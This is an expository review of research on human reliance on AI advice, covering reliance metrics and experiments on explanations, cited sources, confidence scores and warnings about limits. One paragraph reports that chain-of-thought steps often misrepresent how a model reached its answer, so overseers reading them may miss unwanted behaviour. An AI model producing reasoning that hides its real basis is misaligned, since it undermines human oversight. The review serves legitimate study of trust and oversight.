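| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

In the traditional column, every right final answer counts as appropriate reliance and every wrong one as a fault, so the share of appropriate reliance equals the person's accuracy. In the hotel example, it would rise from 63 to 69 per cent, and to 70 if she copied the AI without thinking.

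The appropriateness view avoids this, but Schemmer and colleagues' measures leave out a real effect of advice. If a doctor and the mole program make the same mistake, the program's agreement may make her surer of her answer and discourage her from looking again. The dominance view includes this effect, but some of its labels are hard to reconcile with the other columns. Correcting a mistake by taking good advice counts as appropriate reliance under the traditional view but as "beneficial overreliance" under the dominance view.

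*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) continues this work by measuring how far AI changes people's decisions, separately from how often they agree with it. Influence was greatest in decisions about X-rays. With MRI scans, people held to their first judgement so strongly that this undermined the AI's potential benefit. A high agreement score could have hidden this, because people who start with the same answer as the AI agree with it without being influenced.

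### What researchers use

Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Ten took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The studies also differed in their measures, and most used several.

| Measure | Studies out of 22 | Hotel example, without explanation | Hotel example, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
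| Accuracy of final answers | 16 | 63% | 69% |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 | 45% | 75% |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 | 75% | 45% |
| Final answers that agree with the AI | 8 | 63% | 81% |
| Switches to the AI's answer after disagreement | 8 | 38% | 68% |
| Accuracy after disagreement | 5 | 55% | 65% |

Five of the six figures rise with the explanation, so a paper that left out the sixth, relative self-reliance, would make the explanation look much better than a paper that included it. None of the six figures alone shows that the person's discrimination stayed the same.

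Thirteen studies reported overreliance, but the word can refer to several measures. In the hotel example with the explanation, the person ends up with the AI's wrong answer in 21 of the 30 cases when the AI is wrong, or 70 per cent. If researchers count only the cases in which she was right at first, the figure is 11 out of 20, or 55 per cent. Raees and Papangelis's formula divides those 11 cases by all 60 disagreements, which gives 18 per cent. A reader who compares overreliance across papers without checking what each paper divided by could mistake a difference in calculation for a difference in behaviour.

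Only eight studies reported underreliance. A researcher who measures only overreliance may conclude that an intervention works when it has just made people reject more advice, right or wrong. A warning that cut the person's switching on wrong advice from 55 to 25 per cent would look excellent to a researcher who didn't notice that switching on right advice had also fallen, from 75 to 45 per cent.

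For numerical estimates, some researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's figure. If a pathologist estimates that a sample contains 20 per cent tumour cells, the AI says 40 and she revises her estimate to 30, the weight is (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20), or 0.5. Raees and Papangelis print this fraction upside down, which would make it 2. The weight measures only the AI's influence, so it doesn't show whether she was right to revise her estimate. If the true figure is 20 per cent, her first estimate was correct and the revision made it worse.

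Twenty of the studies asked people for a first answer before showing them the advice. Researchers need this answer to calculate relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance, and to know whether the person changed her mind. But asking for it also changes the situation they want to study. A doctor who has written down that a mole is harmless may be slower to accept advice to the contrary, or may have looked at the mole more carefully than she would in a clinic where she sees the program's answer first. Four studies, including some of those twenty, showed the advice together with the question. This is closer to how many products work, but doesn't reveal what the person would have answered unaided.

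Twenty studies also used questionnaires, usually about people's confidence in their decisions, the effort involved or their trust. Raees and Papangelis argue that such ratings cannot establish whether reliance was appropriate, and the loose link between ratings and behaviour supports this. Ratings are still useful for finding out why people behaved as they did. For example, two doctors with the same relative AI reliance of 0.45 may need different help if one distrusts the program and the other trusts it but is too sure of herself.

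Most of the 22 studies measured reliance in a single session, using questions with a fixed answer where people could accept or reject the advice. A language model's output rarely fits this pattern. Someone who asks for a two-page report may keep most of it, correct one figure and miss an error in another. Researchers could check each claim in the report separately and count a corrected error as wrong advice that the person rejected. They would still need to decide how much each claim matters, and the person would normally have no initial answer of their own to compare with the report.

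## What explanations of a system's answers do to trust

In the invented hotel example, the explanation made the person follow more of the AI's advice but did not help her tell good advice from bad. Experiments have found much the same. These results count against the usual argument for explanations, which is that they let users catch a system's wrong answers.

Suppose the mole program classifies a mole as harmless and highlights the ruler lying beside it. The doctor sees that the program relied on the ruler and discounts its answer. If the program had highlighted the mole's smooth border, she would have had a reason to accept the answer. If explanations work this way, they should lead people to accept more of a system's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones.

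On a rival account, the doctor trusts the program more because it gives a reason, as a competent adviser would, but she never weighs the reason itself. Explanations should then lead people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites research that supports this account, in which people's trust was about the same whether the explanations were genuine or placebos with no useful information.

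### More agreement with right and wrong advice

By 2020, many studies had reported that people decide better when an AI system explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, the AI alone 87.0 per cent, and people with the AI's help 74.6 per cent. Anything that made people agree with such an AI more often would have raised their accuracy, even if they had ignored what the explanation said.

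Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right about 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. Some participants saw its answer with a confidence figure, while others also saw an explanation. For the logic questions, the explanation was a short written argument. For the reviews, it was usually highlighted words from the text. A method called LIME chose these words by removing words from the review, recording how the AI's answer changed, and fitting a simple formula to the changes.

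On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant improvement. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89 per cent without an explanation and 88 per cent when highlights explained the AI's answer. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

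As in the hotel example, average accuracy can hide this pattern. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews in each set, so a gain of 2 points on those 42 would cancel a loss of 10.5 points on the other eight.

In Bansal and colleagues' study, participants were not significantly more accurate when one of the researchers chose convincing phrases to highlight by hand than when the AI chose them. The researchers also showed reasons for both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less on those reviews, but were not significantly more accurate. The AI was right about 18 of the 25 reviews on which it was least sure, so people needed to identify which of its answers were wrong, and doubting it more in general did not help them do that.

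Book reviews were an exception, because explanations raised people's accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less. An explanation may therefore be less persuasive when people can already see that the answer is wrong.

### Features and examples

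An explanation that highlights features shows which ones influenced the answer, but the user still has to decide whether they should have. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared this kind of explanation with explanations based on similar examples. Participants thought aloud as they made two kinds of prediction with an AI's help. They drew on intuitions about the likely outcome, which features mattered, and what the AI was bad at.

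The feature-based explanations did not improve people's decisions and increased their overreliance on the AI. People did better with example-based explanations, which also helped people and the AI together outperform either alone.

The mole program illustrates one possible reason. If it highlights an irregular border, a doctor may agree that irregular borders are a warning sign and accept the answer without asking whether this border is irregular enough to matter. If it instead shows four similar moles with their laboratory results, she can compare them herself. She would have reason to doubt a confident answer if she noticed that none of them looked much like her patient's mole, or that two were cancerous and two harmless.

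Examples may help only when users can judge whether the similarity is relevant. A patient shown the same four moles might simply be impressed that the program had found them.

### The cost of checking

People may also accept bad advice because checking it isn't worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that earlier experiments gave people little reason to use the explanations. For example, if an AI explains its calorie estimate for a meal by listing the calories in each ingredient, checking the list takes about as much effort as estimating the total yourself.

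They tested this idea with mazes. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the path to it highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error. The mazes were 10, 25 or 50 squares wide.

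In the first of five studies, with 340 participants, people who saw the highlighted path accepted fewer wrong exits on the large mazes, but it made no notable difference on the small and medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a reduction on the medium mazes too, so an explanation may have to make checking much easier before people bother to check. In later studies, overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier to understand, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more for right ones.

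A made-up example shows how these results fit together. Suppose a participant loses 20 points for a wrong answer and measures her effort in points too. The AI is wrong one time in five, so she loses 4 points on average if she accepts its answers unchecked. Solving a small maze takes 1 point of effort, and solving a large one takes 10. Checking the AI's answer takes 1 point if she can trace a highlighted path and 4 if she has to follow written directions ("left, up, right, up"). If she finds an error, she must then solve the maze herself, which adds a fifth of the solving effort on average.

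| Situation | Solve it alone | Check the explanation | Accept unchecked | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, highlighted path | 1 | 1.2 | 4 | Solve |
| Large maze, highlighted path | 10 | 3 | 4 | Check |
| Large maze, written directions | 10 | 6 | 4 | Accept |
| Large maze, written directions, errors cost double | 10 | 6 | 8 | Check |

The highlighted path makes no difference on the small maze, because the user would solve it herself. On the large maze, she would accept the AI's answer if it came without an explanation, but the path makes the answer worth checking. Written directions contain the same information but take too much effort to follow unless more is at stake.

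People rarely calculate such trade-offs, and Vasconcelos and colleagues assume that they unconsciously weigh the effort involved. The results still count against the view that explanations never reduce overreliance. But mazes are an unusually favourable test of explanations, because a path that crosses a wall proves that the answer is wrong.

### What an explanation lets people verify

Fok and Weld (2023) generalize this point in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that spelling out the AI's reasoning is not enough. They add that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation method. If they are right, better highlights alone will not solve the problem.

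Afroogh and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a radiologist who has found a lesion on a mammogram and must decide whether to take a tissue sample. The AI's explanation highlights the lesion she has already found. This confirms that the AI identified the same area, but not that its assessment of the lesion is correct, which only a laboratory test can establish.

Fok and Weld also distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the strategy behind it. Suppose a doctor follows the mole program on clear photographs because it is more accurate on them than she is. When the program is wrong, following it is a mistake by outcome, but her strategy was still sound. She cannot avoid these mistakes without some way to verify individual answers, so a fair test of an explanation should check whether it gave her a way to avoid them.

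Their rule may be slightly too strict. A doctor who sees the program highlight a ruler learns that its answer is poor evidence about the mole, even though she hasn't verified whether the mole is harmless. Explanations can also reveal a pattern of errors across many cases, as in Jacovi and colleagues' example of a model that is right more often on some kinds of case than on others. These uses don't require verifying any particular answer, but the explanation must accurately describe how the program works. That wasn't necessary with the maze, where a participant could use a path without knowing how the AI had found it.

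### Sources and contradictions in chatbot answers

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers without being asked, and often link to web pages as sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested reasons and sources separately. In the study, 308 people each received eight difficult questions with two possible answers, along with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were right. Each answer came with a paragraph of supporting details, three links, both or neither.

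The table shows how often people agreed with Theta. The last two columns, calculated from these figures, show how often people would be right overall if Theta were right on 50 per cent of questions, as in the experiment, or on 90 per cent.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Overall accuracy, Theta right on 50% | Overall accuracy, Theta right on 90% |
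|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

When Theta gave only an answer, people agreed with its wrong answers more often than its right ones, because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. The false answers therefore sounded more plausible.

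Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Participants rated how well each explanation justified its answer, averaging 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. They also became more confident in their own final answers, even when Theta had misled them. Sources, by contrast, raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.

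Whether a chatbot should give an explanation as well as sources depends partly on how often it is right. If Theta were right on 90 per cent of questions, people would do better with both, because they would accept more right answers and this would outweigh the extra mistakes. They would do equally well with either design if Theta were right on about 57 per cent of questions. This calculation assumes that people would respond in the same way to a more accurate chatbot, which the experiment did not test.

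Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had sources but didn't open them. Careful people may be more likely both to open sources and to answer correctly, so the sources may not account for the whole difference.

Users can also take sources as a sign of competence. Some participants said that an answer seemed more credible just because it had links. The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues cite research in which popular AI search tools often produced statements that their sources did not support. If users don't open the links, the links could therefore increase their trust in a false answer.

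Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. For instance, it answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contained such a contradiction and 83.3 per cent when it did not. These explanations gave people the information they needed to refute the answer, as supporters of explanations hope, but people still usually accepted it, even though none of the contradictions took expert knowledge to spot.

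Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. Kim and colleagues did not add or remove contradictions in the chatbot text they collected, so those three questions may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Explanations that cite the question

Experienced people with a strong reason to be right may use explanations better. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 skilled trivia players who competed in teams with 16 AI agents. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, then saw answers from two agents, each with a confidence score and a short explanation. The team then chose a final answer. The players' first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time, and their final answers 81.7 per cent.

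One question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. An agent used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered carbon with 93 per cent confidence. Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so the answer is element 7, nitrogen. A player who sees the agent's working can correct the error in seconds, much as a participant can see where a path goes through a wall.

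Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12 per cent more often. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, because players could compare the citation with the question. In one match, a team switched to an agent with a lower confidence score because they trusted its citation more, and the new answer was right.

Gor and colleagues warn that their study cannot establish cause, because the agents that cited clues may also have been better at answering, or may have cited them more often on easier questions. An observer who coded the teams' discussions attributed 4.4 per cent of the revised answers mainly to explanations, compared with 54.8 per cent to agreement between agents and 35.0 per cent to the players' own knowledge.

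Players did not always judge explanations by the features that best predicted a right answer. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the explanations and tested how well each one predicted whether the answer was right and whether players would choose it. The best predictor of a right answer was a language model's rating of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question, which was 76 per cent accurate. Players' choices depended more on surface features such as quotations, whose presence predicted those choices with 70 per cent accuracy. Grounding in evidence was the only feature among the six best predictors of both.

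An agent can easily add a quotation to a wrong answer. If developers learned that players preferred answers with quotations and trained their agents to include more of them, users could come to trust the answers more even though the answers were no better. A quotation protects users only if they read it and check whether it supports the answer.

### A plausible reason may not be the real one

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the system reached its answer. People often assume that explanations are faithful. Kim and colleagues interviewed 16 ChatGPT users, nine of whom thought its explanations were at least partly faithful. Some of the nine cited the step-by-step layout or the sources as reasons. Other participants, most of whom knew a lot about language models, rejected this idea. One said that ChatGPT's explanations describe how a normal person would reach the answer.

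A system can give a correct answer with a false reason, or with a sound reason that did not produce the answer. Suppose the mole program correctly identifies a cancer and gives an irregular border as its reason. If the border is in fact smooth, the reason is false. If the border is irregular but the program relied on the ruler, the reason is sound but unfaithful. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of news claims in which GPT-4 labelled reports correctly but gave incorrect reasons in 25 per cent of its explanations.

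Researchers can test whether highlights are faithful by replacing what the model has learned with random numbers. A faithful method should then highlight something different, but Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods kept producing similar pictures. In an example from Cynthia Rudin, a method gave almost the same explanation for labelling a photograph of a dog "husky" as for labelling it "flute". A user who saw only the husky explanation would probably find it convincing.

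A reader cannot always tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault. In a brain-imaging study that Afroogh and colleagues describe, an AI chose scanning procedures from written requests, and a highlighting method marked the words that influenced its choice. Removing those words made the AI much less accurate, so its choices did depend on them. But experts found that the highlights often missed the clinically decisive terms. The AI may not have used those terms, or the method may have failed to detect that it did.

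Afroogh and colleagues argue that explaining one model with a simpler one is self-defeating. If the simple model matched the original completely, people could use it instead and would have nothing left to explain. If it did not match, they would need another model to explain the difference, and so on without end. The second half of this argument sets too high a standard for explanations. A street map leaves out most of a city, but people can use it without a second map of what it omits if they know roughly where it is accurate. The practical problem with many explanations is that users do not know where the explanations are accurate.

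Chain of thought, the steps a language model writes out before its final answer, has a similar problem. Afroogh and colleagues cite work by Turpin and colleagues in which these steps often failed to reflect how the model had reached its decision, even though they look like a record of its reasoning. Developers who rely on the steps to look for signs of unwanted behaviour may miss whatever the steps leave out.

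How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on what the user wants it for. A trivia player can correct the sum about boron and fluorine whether or not the agent used it to reach its answer, because she is checking a claim about chemistry. A doctor who wants to know whether the mole program will work in a clinic without rulers needs to know what the program actually relies on. A sound but unfaithful explanation could lead her to trust the program in a clinic where it would fail.

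### Can explanations calibrate trust?

Afroogh and colleagues list the belief that explanations can calibrate users' trust as one of five "false assumptions" in research on explainable AI. Their main evidence is an experiment in which people treated explanations as a general sign of competence instead of judging the content of each one. They also cite a study of 457 clinicians, whose diagnostic accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they received advice and explanations from a biased AI. The explanations did not prevent this drop, but the study does not show that they contributed to it, since biased advice can lower accuracy without any explanation.

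Their claim conflicts with several results if it is meant to be universal. People accepted fewer wrong exits from large mazes when they could see the path, and fewer wrong chatbot answers when they had sources. They also relied less on wrong answers when they saw contradictory explanations or the highlights on book reviews, though the reasons are less certain.

Afroogh and colleagues could reply that they are criticising only explanations produced after the fact to make a complex model's decisions understandable. That would exclude the link to a population table, which does not explain a model, and the paths through the mazes, which came from a simulation. Their narrower claim has considerable support, although the book reviews remain an exception. Chen and colleagues' feature-based explanations and most of Bansal and colleagues' highlights either failed to help people reject wrong advice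 or made them accept more of it.

They also make their own exception for designs that require the user to verify an answer actively, for example by asking why it might be wrong. But Vasconcelos and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, measures to make people think harder reduced reliance on both right and wrong advice. Requiring users to verify an answer helps little if the explanation contains nothing they can check.

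Counting studies does not settle whether explanations help. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and classified the effects of interventions as positive in seven, negative in five and not explicit in six. Not all of these interventions were explanations, and a count gives a small effect as much weight as a large one. One would also expect mixed results if the benefit depends on whether people can check the answer easily, because this varies so much between tasks.

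The favourable experiments mostly show better reliance, which can happen without better-calibrated trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust from affecting their results by calling the AI's answers "suggestions", giving it no human features and not telling participants how accurate it was. The highlighted path through the maze probably reduced overreliance by making errors easy to find, not by changing what people thought of the AI. A participant who can trace the path herself has little need to trust the AI on that maze, and she may learn nothing about how far to trust it on a later maze with no path shown.

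## What disclosing confidence, limits and possible bias does to trust

A doctor usually cannot check the mole program's answer as easily as someone can trace a path through a maze, but she may still be able to use information about how likely the answer is to be wrong. Confidence scores, statements of limits and warnings about bias can all tell her this, though they don't give a reason for the answer. Warnings about bias identify people or cases that the training data covered badly.

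### When a confidence score is useful

A calibrated confidence score can still be unhelpful if it is the same for every answer. If the program showed its overall accuracy, 84 per cent, beside each answer, the doctor could not tell which ones to follow. She could if it showed 90 per cent on clear photographs and 60 per cent on blurred ones. If it wrongly showed 90 per cent on blurred photographs as well, she would follow its answers on both kinds.

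Even accurate scores help only if she is the better judge in some cases. When a low score shows that the program may well be wrong, she may be even more likely to be wrong herself. If blur cut her accuracy to 50 per cent, she should follow the program on every photograph, which she could have done without the scores. If she instead decided for herself whenever the score was 60 per cent, her overall accuracy would fall from 84 to 82 per cent.

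Language models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results on factual questions, in which a randomly chosen right answer usually has a 70 to 85 per cent chance of having higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. This limits what a model can achieve by withholding doubtful answers. In the paper's example, a model that gets 25 of 100 questions wrong has to withhold more than half of its right answers to bring its error rate down to 5 per cent. It then answers fewer than 40 questions and still gets about two of them wrong.

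An agent's confidence can be least informative when a person most needs it. In the trivia matches that Gor and colleagues studied, players had a decision to make only when they disagreed with an agent, and in those cases choosing the answer by the agents' confidence did little better than chance. The 16 agents had different builders, so 93 per cent confidence from one did not necessarily mean the same as 93 per cent from another. On the question about boron and fluorine, the agent that got the arithmetic wrong gave a higher confidence than the team's other agent, which gave the right answer with 87 per cent confidence.

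Players also treated agreement like a signal of confidence. When one of the two agents repeated a team's wrong first answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5 per cent of the time. Two sources that share a mistake can therefore do more harm than one that is openly unsure.

### Pilots and income predictions

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports an early test of changing confidence information. In a flight simulator, 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches with a program that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the program was overall, while the other half saw its continually updated confidence in its own performance.

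Pilots who saw the updates estimated the program's accuracy more precisely. They also had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that people can use confidence scores sensibly without making better decisions. They asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, using 1994 US census data such as age, occupation and marital status. After 20 practice cases, participants made their own prediction in each of 40 cases and then chose between it and an AI model's. Some of them also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

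The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of model confidence between 50 and 100 per cent. The model was right in 75 per cent of the cases, which matches the average of the bands' midpoints, so its confidence scores were about right overall. Participants on their own were right 65 per cent of the time.

Without the confidence scores, participants chose the model's prediction about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. With the scores, they chose it much more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent. This held even for participants who had to decide whether to hand the case over before they saw the model's prediction. Zhang and colleagues call this better trust calibration, though they measured people's choices, which Lee and See would call reliance.

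Final accuracy did not improve significantly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because the cases where the model had low confidence were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the model at every confidence level. Participants therefore gained nothing by using their own judgement in those cases, and they already mostly agreed with the model when its confidence was high.

The researchers had tried to give some participants an advantage by withholding marital status from the model and telling them they had done so. But the model was almost as accurate without it (83 per cent, compared with 84), so knowing it gave participants little to add. Extra information helps a person improve on a system's predictions only if it would correct the system's mistakes.

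The pilots may have been in a better position than someone predicting a stranger's income from a table because they had a second source of evidence in how the aircraft responded to their actions. A low confidence figure gave them a reason to look at that evidence again.

Zhang and colleagues also tested explanations on nine people, who saw bars showing how much each fact had pushed the model towards its prediction. Mixed bars could have been a sign that a prediction was uncertain, but these people chose the model's predictions about as often at every level of confidence, much like people who saw neither bars nor scores. With only nine people, the study could have missed a modest effect. It did find a difference between the bars and the confidence scores, which suggests that people find it easier to use a plain statement of uncertainty than to infer uncertainty from reasons.

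### What language models know and what users think they know

Chatbot users usually see no confidence score, so they have to judge how sure the chatbot is from its wording. The probabilities that the underlying model assigns to answers may be more informative than that wording. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can directly read the probability the model assigns to each option. For a short written answer, they can ask the model whether the answer is true and read the probability it gives to "true".

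Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared the models' internal confidence with users' confidence in their answers. They showed people questions with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The calibration gap is the difference between the model and users in how well their confidence matches the model's accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well their confidence separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

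In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' default explanations and tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. The researchers had chosen questions across the whole range of model confidence, and the models answered only 50 to 63 per cent of them correctly. Users would normally see a smaller share of doubtful answers, so the size of the overestimate may differ in everyday use.

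In the second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied the explanations' length, using three lengths, and their opening wording, which expressed low, medium or high confidence. People became more confident when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer, even if the extra length didn't make the answer more accurate.

Both gaps narrowed when the explanations' wording matched the model's internal confidence, sounding unsure when that confidence was low. Users were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though the answers had not changed. Few participants knew the subjects well, so they had little to go on except the explanation, and experts might gain less.

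Disclosing a model's confidence would probably help users much more than giving them better-sounding reasons. In *When Should I Trust This?*, users' ratings of chatbot answers would rank a right answer above a wrong one only about 55 per cent of the time. The models' own confidence does so 70 to 85 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but it suggests that models have information about their errors that users never receive.

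Matched wording is imprecise, because words such as "probably" mean different things to different people and three levels of certainty cannot distinguish 65 per cent from 80. The wording also has to be based on a confidence figure that tracks accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues used internal probabilities, which earlier research had found more accurate than asking a model to state its confidence. A chatbot that added doubtful phrases to every answer would lower users' confidence in both right and wrong answers.

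The experiments mainly measured what people believed. A user who learns that an answer is doubtful still needs another source of information, or she will be in the same position as the people who predicted incomes.

### Warning people about a system's limits

A developer can also describe a system's weaknesses before people use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the UK and a real system for recognising skin cancer, much like the mole program. Each participant judged 15 of its predictions. Every photograph came with a melanoma score, a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, and a reliability score, which measured how similar the photograph was to the system's training data.

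The melanoma and reliability scores could conflict. For example, the melanoma score might be 98 out of 100, which looks nearly certain, while the reliability score was only 11. A user should be cautious about the melanoma score in that case, because the low reliability score means that the photograph is unlike those the system learned from.

All participants received a general introduction to the system. One group saw no example predictions. A second saw examples in which the system was confident, a third saw examples in which it was not, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same mole could change the prediction a great deal.

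People who received the warning rated their trust in individual predictions at an average of 73 per cent, compared with 67 per cent in the group without examples. They also estimated the system's accuracy about six points higher. Scores on a general trust questionnaire did not differ reliably once the researchers accounted for differences between the groups, such as how readily people trusted AI beforehand.

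The warning itself probably did not cause the rise. The fifth group had also seen two examples that the first group had not. The group that saw the same mix of examples without the warning is a fairer comparison. Its trust was only about two points lower, a difference that chance could explain. Seeing how the system works may have raised trust, with the warning adding little or nothing.

Whether trust became better calibrated depends on which measure of performance it is compared with. Ventura and colleagues used six, including accuracy and the share of melanomas that the system caught. The group with the warning and the group without examples differed significantly on three of the six. In all five groups, average trust was close to the system's accuracy on the cases that participants saw. But an average can hide poor resolution, as it did for the doctor who trusts the mole program at 84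 per cent on every photograph. These comparisons don't show whether people trusted the right predictions more than the wrong ones.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the particular cases people saw mattered far more than what they learned beforehand. The set of cases explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how far trust was from performance, and the introduction explained only about 3 per cent more. But part of the effect of the cases is arithmetic, because the system's performance differed between the sets, so the distance from it would differ even if everyone's trust were the same. For the trust ratings themselves, the cases explained 6.4 per cent of the variation and the introduction a further 5.4 per cent.

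Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, which may be because participants did not see the true diagnoses. They could notice that two scores conflicted, but not that a prediction was wrong. A warning about blurred photographs would be more likely to help a doctor who later sees the laboratory results.

### Honesty, transparency and fairness about risk

Mehrotra and colleagues tested whether disclosure works better when it comes with a stated principle. People trust one another partly because of their integrity, so the researchers had an AI assistant express integrity in three ways. The 160 participants, 40 in each of four conditions, each estimated the calories in 15 pictured dishes.

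For each dish, participants chose one of four calorie figures and then saw the assistant's choice with an explanation. They ticked a box if they thought the assistant could estimate better than they could, and chose whether to use its answer or their own. They gained 10 points for a right answer and lost 10 for a wrong one, and the three highest scorers could win a voucher. Participants then saw the correct figure and could adjust their trust on a meter from 0 to 100. The assistant was right on 11 of the 15 dishes, and its errors came in the same rounds in every condition.

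The baseline explanation gave the source of the nutrition data, the calorie total and the chosen option, in about 55 words. The other explanations were more than twice as long:

- **Honesty:** the assistant stated that it was important to be honest, pointed out a food it could not identify, and explained that it had little training data on such foods. It also explained what its confidence figure meant.
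- **Transparency:** the assistant stated that it was important to be transparent and described how it had matched the meal to a similar dish. A picture showed how good the match was.
- **Fairness about risk:** the assistant stated that it was important to be fair and unbiased, and traced its doubts to the people who had labelled its training photographs. For one Indian curry, all the labellers were from Western countries and none was listed as a chef. They had variously labelled one item as a bay leaf, fish, chicken or beef.

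Mehrotra and colleagues classified each decision by their rules for appropriate trust. They counted the participant or the AI, whichever was nearer the correct figure, as better at the task. The table shows the share of decisions in each category. The last row adds appropriate trust and inconsistency with a good outcome, which gives the share of decisions in which participants chose whichever was nearer, or chose either when both were equally near.

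| Category | Baseline | Honesty | Transparency | Fairness about risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | 41.8% | 43.3% | 41.0% | 55.2% |
| Overtrust | 5.0% | 5.3% | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| Undertrust | 12.3% | 15.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Inconsistency, good outcome | 32.7% | 28.5% | 30.2% | 21.8% |
| Inconsistency, bad outcome | 7.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| Good choices in all | 74.5% | 71.8% | 71.2% | 77.0% |

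Fairness about risk was the only condition with significantly more appropriate trust than the baseline. The odds that a decision showed appropriate trust were about 1.8 times as high as in the baseline.

The fairness explanations seem mainly to have brought people's choices into line with their stated beliefs, rather than improved those choices. Appropriate trust rose by 13.4 points, but inconsistent decisions with good outcomes, in which participants chose well while saying they thought the other party was better, fell by 10.9. Good choices overall therefore rose by only 2.5 points, which could easily be chance with 600 decisions in each condition.

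Some of these decisions also could not affect the participant's score, because she and the assistant had picked the same figure. Each still counted as either appropriate trust or an inconsistency. The results combine these decisions with the rest, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from cases in which trust could affect the outcome.

Mehrotra and colleagues report that overtrust was higher than the baseline in all three conditions, and undertrust was higher in two of them. These figures don't support their suggestion that the explanations helped participants correct both, whichever principle the explanations stressed.

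The rise in overtrust under fairness, from 5.0 to 8.8 per cent, was not statistically significant. This is weak reassurance, because the model's estimate is compatible with anything from a fall in the odds of about 60 per cent to a nineteenfold increase. The figures may also understate the problem. Under the published rules, overtrust was possible only on the four dishes that the assistant got wrong, because nobody could be closer to the correct figure when the assistant had chosen it. If so, overtrust occurred in about a third of those decisions under fairness and fewer than a fifth at baseline. However, the model showed no link between overtrust and the assistant's errors, which is hard to reconcile with the rules and is a reason to treat all the categories with some caution.

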